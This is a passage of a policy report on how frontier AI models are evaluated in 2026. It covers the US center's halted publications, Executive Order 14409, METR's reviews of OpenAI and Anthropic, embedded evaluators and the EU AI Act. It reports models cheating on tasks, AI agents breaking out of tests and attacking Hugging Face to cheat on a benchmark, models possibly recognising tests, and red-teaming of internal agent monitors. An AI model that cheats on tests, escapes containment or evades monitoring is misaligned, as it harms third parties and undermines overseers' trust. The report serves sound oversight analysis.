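### What ten million dollars buys

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP puts AISI's budget at about eight times the center's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one and says AISI has more than three times as many staff.

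A budget of $10 million a year buys a lot of computing but much less new evidence. One laboratory trial like Active Site's would take almost a fifth of it. At an assumed cost of $250,000 a year per employee, including overheads, 40 employees would use up the whole budget.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told a House committee in July that the center could use more resources. The specialists it needs can earn more at companies, so he wants to bring them in for limited "tours of duty". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is sponsoring a bill that would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. He thinks it needs closer to $100 million, slightly more than AISI's budget. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported him, so the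 obstacle doesn't seem to be partisan.

All these comparisons leave out whatever the intelligence agencies spend on testing AI models. This omission has mattered more since June 2026, when Trump gave the agencies the leading role in cyber tests.

### Testing models from a Chinese company

Much of the center's best-known public work concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. The center published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It needed no agreement with the company because anyone can download the models.

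In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, credits the center with publicly comparing the leading Chinese models with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also credits it with finding significant security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses decide what to avoid. The center's evaluations of Chinese models also covered propaganda and censorship, a subject Khanna (2026) raised in a separate letter.

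The September 2025 evaluation was mostly a complementary test. DeepSeek had little reason to publish a study of its own security weaknesses or of how its models handle topics that the Chinese government censors.

The US government wants American companies to lead, so it has a stake in how Chinese models rank. Readers should therefore consider the methods as well as the verdict. When a model's weights are open, a skeptic can download the same version and rerun the test, but only if the center publishes enough detail to repeat it.

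### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and a voluntary framework for companies to submit their models.

Three bodies lead this work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the center, although the center had been testing models for the government for two years.

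A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold on the classified tests. The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The order is less clear about who applies it to a particular model, saying only that a company may ask "the Federal Government" whether its model qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, assumes in its proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold, which is probably how it will work in practice.

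If a model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together. The partners can then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before others exploit them.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that allows two days still fits the description. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Mythos Preview went only to partners, so a period tied to public release would never have ended. But the order does not specify what should happen if a company skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once.

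The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service points to gaps in a voluntary scheme. A major developer could decline to take part, the threshold could cover too few models, or the review could be too short to find the danger. The order provides no new money. A government store of sensitive model details would also attract hackers.

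Its scope is also narrow because the threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The center has tested for a wider range of dangers, but it no longer has the leading role.

Because the test is classified, a company can't run it alone, so it almost by definition complements the company's own testing. It can draw on what the NSA knows about real attacks, but no outsider can repeat it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one agency would both set the standard and verify the results, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes.

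The arrangement is also not quite as voluntary as the order suggests. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to require a license for distributing an Anthropic model, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). This was the legal basis for the block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the block barred access by any foreign national, even one living in the United States. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this because it limits only what the order itself authorizes.

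A company deciding whether to submit its model therefore knows that the same government can restrict the model by other means. That threat may persuade companies to cooperate, but it may also make them less willing to discuss a worrying result while there is still time to fix the problem.

### When and why the center stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal first reported on June 9, 2026, that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments. The article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter, who named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The halt was to last while agencies put the new executive order into effect, and internal testing continued.

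While finishing the order, White House officials had already made the center take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to the same people. The report doesn't say that the agreements themselves ended.

The article gives two explanations for the halt, both from unnamed sources. The first is that the government was changing how it tests models, and officials wanted to finish the new process before publishing more. The second is a struggle for control. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the center's power. The White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and did not explain the halt.

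They are compatible, but the practical one has weakened over time. The administration said it had completed the framework by its August 1 deadline. AP found in November that the center still was not publishing its research.

Security is a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show attackers which model to use and for what. But AISI published its main findings on Mythos Preview within days, without printing its test questions or explaining how to repeat an attack, and the American center could do the same. The argument for secrecy is weaker still for Chinese open-weight models, because attackers can already download and test them.

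In June, Congress began asking about the halt. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let the center keep working and, as far as possible, publish. He welcomed the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency and the center to work together. He argued for publication mainly on economic grounds, saying that open findings help other researchers and companies build better tests.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 about the missing director and a narrower gap in publication. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, says the center had stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest work. This implies the center had published some work, though it is unclear whether it did so before or after the June instruction. The joint finding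 on Kimi K3 in July also suggests the halt had exceptions, at least for work with the British on Chinese models.

### What still came out in the autumn

The center did keep publishing guidance. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for AI companies, which the center developed with the NSA and CISA. ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, reports that the practices deal with AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls during training or testing. They cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the practices, for instance, a company should confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work, and should also notify the government.

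This advice draws on the center's experience of running secure tests, and it was needed after the summer's accidents. But it does not assess any model, so readers cannot learn from it whether a particular model was likely to break out of its test environment.

A test called DualChem comes closer to filling the gap. It is the first product of a partnership that the center formed in February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing systems. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests.

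Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often recognized that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

An answer to one of these questions isn't necessarily a failure, since most people who ask how to make a compound have a good reason. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is stronger evidence of a problem, because it suggests that the models are cautious about the wrong questions. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but correct written answers don't measure that, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed for biology.

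DualChem shows a workable way to divide the labor. The government chose which danger to test for, and Scale, a private company, produced the questions, kept them private and ran the models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could build such tests for any other field the government cares about.

The partnership took more than a year and a half to produce its first test, which is slow when companies release frontier models every few weeks. Scale also works for private customers, so the government should check the company's results before relying on them. The center could rerun the test on a sample of the models at little cost.

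### A framework that only participants may read

The voluntary framework, the main product of Executive Order 14409, is still not public. Stanciuc (2026) reported on August 4, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that when the White House finished the framework, an official said talks on the next steps were under way.

Five Democratic senators had written the day before to ask for an unclassified account of how the administration limits access to advanced models. They argued that customers who fear sudden restrictions on American models might switch to Chinese ones. They wanted Congress to put a public framework into law.

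Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that brings cases against abuses of executive power, asked for the records on August 7. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the group's lawsuit to enforce the request in early September. The first response came quickly from the White House science office, which sent 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes them as almost entirely redacted. They revealed little more than the names of two officials in the discussion.

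Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the program. On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post based on the government's letter, counts 30 withheld records and 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and says it came despite an agreement in September.

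The government is withholding the framework document under the freedom of information law's exemptions for classified material, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. The last exemption usually protects advice and drafts better than a policy already in use, so a court might reject it here. But the document's classification could be enough to keep it secret.

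Secrecy makes sense for the test questions and perhaps for the exact threshold, but it is much harder to justify for the program's legal basis. Participating companies can see details that citizens and most legislators cannot, which makes it difficult to check whether the government treats rival companies alike. This is a concern because the White House has removed a center director who once worked at Anthropic, and some officials attribute the removal to the White House's feud with that company.

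Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that a secret process invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. The documents released so far show neither corruption nor such mistakes, but they aren't enough to rule them out.

### Three ways to add a check

The Federation of American Scientists wants to keep the executive order and add assessors from outside the deciding agencies. These would be federally funded research and development centers, which universities and nonprofits run under long-term government contracts. The federation names four candidates that have worked on AI and cybersecurity with the relevant agencies, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do when the government approves cloud computing services. NIST would also publish the criteria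 for becoming a trusted partner.

These centers don't depend on money from AI companies, because their contracts restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, so they could start sooner than a new institution. Another step would add time and cost, according to the proposal. A larger weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors. An assessor could catch technical errors in the NSA's tests, but might hesitate to tell its main customer that the threshold was wrong.

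Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026, to make review mandatory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

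The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with deployment.

This would fix several faults in the current scheme. A company could not opt out, the review would cover weapons as well as hacking, and the NSA would see the company's own tests, so it could review their quality and run complementary tests. The deadline would stop the government from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. Companies update their models all the time, so the number of reviews would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to publish findings, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to volunteer them.

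The White House has chosen a lighter approach, a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies promised to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

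Auditing whether a model works as its designers intended is useful after a year in which agents broke out of tests and attacked strangers. But a model that works as intended can still help a criminal break into a hospital, so the audit would need a separate test of dangerous abilities alongside it. The accord is also unenforceable, and according to AP the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Illinois and California have also turned to private auditors, but through state law.

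### Could private evaluators replace the government?

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help companies but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would give the work to the NSA.

The claim about capacity is too broad, because in unclassified testing private groups seem at least as capable as the public body that would need to replace them. Irregular and Active Site have run demanding tests, and the government's center relied on Scale to build DualChem.

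His claim holds up better for the most sensitive cyber tests. A private evaluator has to buy unpublished software flaws at high prices, while the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, presumably has some already. But outsiders don't know how many of its staff can get the best performance out of an AI model, and secret knowledge of hacking will not make up for a weak harness.

The point about clearances describes current practice more than a permanent limit, because the government decides who gets a clearance. It has already cleared people at nonprofits and universities, including those that run the research centers the Federation of American Scientists recommends. Those centers are private evaluators by this report's definition, and they have secure facilities and experience with classified work. The government could also clear some staff at Irregular or METR, but it would then control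 which evaluators could do the work, and cleared staff could say less publicly about their findings.

A stronger argument for government review is that private evaluators lack authority. AP notes that AI companies can limit these evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. A private group that finds something alarming can warn the company or the public, but it cannot demand more time or stop a release. More money and more clearances would not change that. A law could give private evaluators a right of access, but someone would still have to enforce it and decide what to do about a bad result.

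That decision belongs with a government, and even Scale, which would profit from doing more of the testing, agrees. That doesn't mean the NSA should design the tests, run them and judge the results alone. The government could set the questions that need classified knowledge and decide what happens after a bad result, while private groups did more of the unclassified testing. A publicly funded center could rerun a sample of their work and publish its findings, as it did with DeepSeek. The White House would first have to lift the halt on publication, which it could do without Congress.

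## Outside experts who review a company's own tests

In a quality review, the reviewer checks whether the company's test measures the relevant danger and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. The reviewer also checks whether the company set its threshold before seeing the scores and whether its conclusion follows from those scores. METR has published several such reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work since October 2025, and describes what each company showed it.

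### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI warned in the model card that determined attackers could retrain such a model to stop it refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could not then withdraw it. So before the release, OpenAI tried the attack itself by training the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, a method called malicious fine-tuning. It then checked whether the retrained model reached "High", a danger level in its own safety rules.

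METR (2025) reviewed this method. OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model, o4-mini, after the same treatment. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI would consider only suggestions for additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and only those it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

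METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a wrong score on it could have changed the model's danger rating. METR asked for extra checks, and an earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance. OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. It also added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, because METR wanted that data to resemble the test.

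OpenAI said it adopted nine of the recommendations. METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations on drawing out a model's abilities, but only two of the six suggestions for additional tests. It told METR why it rejected the others.

METR recommended clear criteria for rating a model "High", and OpenAI partly addressed this. OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share those thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had recorded them. METR therefore could not know from the tests alone what score would have counted as dangerous.

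METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions, but the reference was evidence about how OpenAI had responded on the threshold.

### Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was safe enough

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its report considered eight ways this could happen, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models. METR had already reviewed a pilot report of this kind, covering two older Claude models, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

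For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the full report, including five passages it removed from the public version. It also supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, though it said Anthropic could publish some of one passage with little downside.

METR agreed with the conclusion but objected to the argument because Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to see whether the model would misbehave, without studying in depth whether the model recognized them as tests. METR was also concerned because it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not used the same software or detection methods for both.

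The other objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Most of these objections were about unclear claims or missing steps in the reasoning. Some of METR's recommendations required more than revising the report. For example, METR wanted Anthropic to train a model to hide its reasoning, to see how well it could do so, and to increase monitoring of the coding tool Claude Code from 10% of use to nearly all of it.

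### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Models were scoring close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on asking staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to Anthropic's report, none of the 16 staff surveyed thought it could.

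According to the system card for Opus 4.6, three respondents first said this was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more doubtful on reflection. METR learned in correspondence that one of them never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen noes and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the reported result and published a second version of its review on that assumption.

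The way Anthropic worded the options matters more than the miscount. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so even sixteen clear answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers suggested danger, which could skew the total. It told staff in the survey's title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR added that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work, as its earlier trials with software developers had shown. The question also missed the possible danger that AI could speed up research dramatically before it fully replaced any researcher.

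METR recommended adding an answer option for chances below 1%, using more neutral wording and surveying a larger sample. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in a dangerous field. If it had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed, because Anthropic had not published enough evidence to support the conclusion.

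### Grading the survey

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how companies should report tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its three lead authors expanded an earlier checklist to cover common shortcomings they had seen in company reports, then revised the standard with advice from outside reviewers. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, partly to find where better reporting would noticeably help readers.

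Anthropic's survey concerns a different danger, but the same three grades also work for a reviewer's usual questions. Based on METR's account of what Anthropic disclosed, the survey would score roughly as follows.

| Question | What Anthropic told readers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure the danger? | It used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, without arguing for the link | ½ |
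| Did respondents know what the model could do? | METR wanted a better description of their access to the model and how long they had it | ½ at most |
| Was the threshold clear? | It named the standard, but METR got the survey questions only privately | ½ |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The system card gave the original answers, but the later report counted a missing answer as a no | ½ |

Anthropic's survey gets about half marks for reporting, but even complete reporting would not have made it a good test, because its lowest answer option covered everything up to 50%. A reporting standard lets outsiders see problems like this, but someone still has to look for them.

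### How long a review takes

METR's reviews have not been especially quick, although a review ought to be quicker than a repeat test because nobody has to run anything. METR finished reviewing the sabotage report three weeks after receiving it, and its review of the research section took more than seven weeks. AISI's automated tests take no more than two weeks, including checking and reporting.

METR gives dates for these reviews but no staff hours, and some of that time must have been spent waiting for replies. The reviews presumably needed almost no computing, but repeating a company's test would not always take many resources either. Anthropic could have asked another 16 employees the same question in an afternoon. The second survey would have had the same flaws as the first, so agreement between them would have made the result look stronger than it was.

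METR published both of its Anthropic reviews after the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks, so they could not have affected its release. METR also said it would have been less confident in its view of sabotage risk without those weeks of use, which had brought no major incidents. A reviewer working before release does not have that evidence. The gpt-oss review came early enough to change OpenAI's tests before the company released the weights.

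### What reviewers can miss

A careful reader can find some weaknesses in a test from its write-up, without access to the model. These include a missing control group, a badly worded survey, or a conclusion stronger than the scores support. In 2025 AISI said that many tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

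Outside reviewers can struggle to catch a flawed measurement. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR knew about the problems only because Anthropic had mentioned them. It became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

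Anthropic can't tell reviewers about problems it hasn't noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. METR's spring review did not cover chemical and biological weapons, but a reviewer who read only descriptions of the classifiers would probably have missed the gap too. Sending harmful requests to the model would have been more likely to reveal it.

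Reviewers also have to trust that they have seen everything relevant. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It saw no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it could not verify that there was none. METR could also point out that Opus 4.6 might have recognized the tests, but measuring how much this had affected the results would require further experiments.

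For problems like these, attacking a system for three weeks may be worth more than spending the same time reading about it. According to METR's list of its publications, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, did the same at OpenAI and reported in October that they had found a number of vulnerabilities there too. These tests complemented the sabotage review and took about as long, but they needed permission to attack a company's internal systems, which is much harder to get than a draft report.

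### More access, with less evidence in public

METR's access grew during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On October 20 METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR again questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

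METR's next review came on November 5, with its most detailed study of a company so far. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR believed that much of the increase came from AI helping with the research.

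METR read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This finding is more serious than the missing survey answer, and METR could reach it only because it had seen the private data.

Readers can't check METR's work, though. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, in a statement that a Swiss site published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown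 Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too.

That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but it would not rule out a second reviewer with the same access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR depends less on Anthropic than Anthropic's own staff do, and it takes no payment for its work, but readers who can't see the evidence still have to trust it.

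### The Hugging Face investigation

Giving outside experts access can also help explain what happened when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

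The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident and how to anticipate similar ones.

A system card would not normally explain such an incident, because nobody designed a test for it. METR wants investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and examine the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior. It has since begun investigating Anthropic's incidents too, but it needs the company's cooperation for each of these steps.

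### Permission and publicity

OpenAI chose what METR could comment on in the gpt-oss review. Anthropic could veto publication of either spring review, but it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR said this was a pilot arrangement and that it wanted companies to control only redactions in future. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the wider problem as a lopsided power dynamic, made worse by potential conflicts of interest and the lack of uniform rules.

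Critics can also object that a review lends a company credibility without giving the reviewer any power to stop a release. METR, for example, agrees that the risk is very low but finds the evidence inadequate, and the first finding makes a better headline for Anthropic.

The reviews have some influence. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected test, and Anthropic rewrote parts of its argument. A company that refused such changes would risk public criticism from an organization whose approval it had sought. But a company under commercial pressure might accept that criticism, and it could choose not to invite the reviewer back. Published reviews can therefore give a regulator useful evidence, but they are a poor substitute for having a regulator.

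### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge. Evaluators who see a model during training could notice problems that never appear in a finished report, and they could ask staff what the report left out.

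Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators wrote an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Editorial control was hard to settle. As late as October 5, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the work.

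Anthropic offered METR better terms than it had in the spring. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had moved into its offices, with nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. They can't see customer data, privileged legal discussions or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can redact only narrow categories of material agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

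Relations at OpenAI were worse. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators, whose work depends on such conversations.

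On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is a quality review in the strict sense. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

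Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better in some ways than those of the gpt-oss review. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

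Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader study of misalignment and asked to examine internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is one of the questions that most need someone inside the company, because an outsider can test a released model but can't see whether managers ignored a warning before releasing it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would also look at how test results affect release decisions.

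## The European Union: companies test, the Commission may step in

METR and Apollo study models inside the companies only with the companies' permission, and Britain's AISI also tests by consent. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a company to hand over documents or open a general-purpose model for testing, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office.

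The Act still leaves most testing to companies. The Commission normally starts by reading their documentation, and tests a model itself only when that isn't enough or when it suspects a serious risk.

### What the company must do

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are roughly the frontier models, whose failure or misuse could do damage across the EU. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that provides such a model must evaluate it with standardized, state-of-the-art methods. It must attack its own model to look for weaknesses and document what it finds. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model secure.

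Article 55 doesn't name a test or set a pass mark. But its "state of the art" requirement arguably covers elicitation, so a company that tests a model with an outdated harness could break the law even if it reports its scores honestly.

All providers of general-purpose models must also draw up technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. For a frontier model, it must describe how the company tested the model and what the results were. The AI Office can ask to see this documentation.

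### Outside evaluators and the Code of Practice

The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 does not mention such evaluators. A company can show that it meets Article 55 by following the Code, at least until the EU has a formal standard. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

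Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

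Both exceptions are sensible but easy to stretch. One keeps minor updates from taking up scarce evaluators' time, but the company itself judges whether the new model is as safe as the old one. The other is needed because qualified evaluators are rare, but a company that offers them only a few days and poor access will find fewer willing to do the work.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act requires companies to have outside experts test very capable models, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. This is a fair summary for signatories, but a company that hasn't signed could try to argue that its own tests are good enough, and it is unclear how the Commission would respond.

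### From documents to a public test

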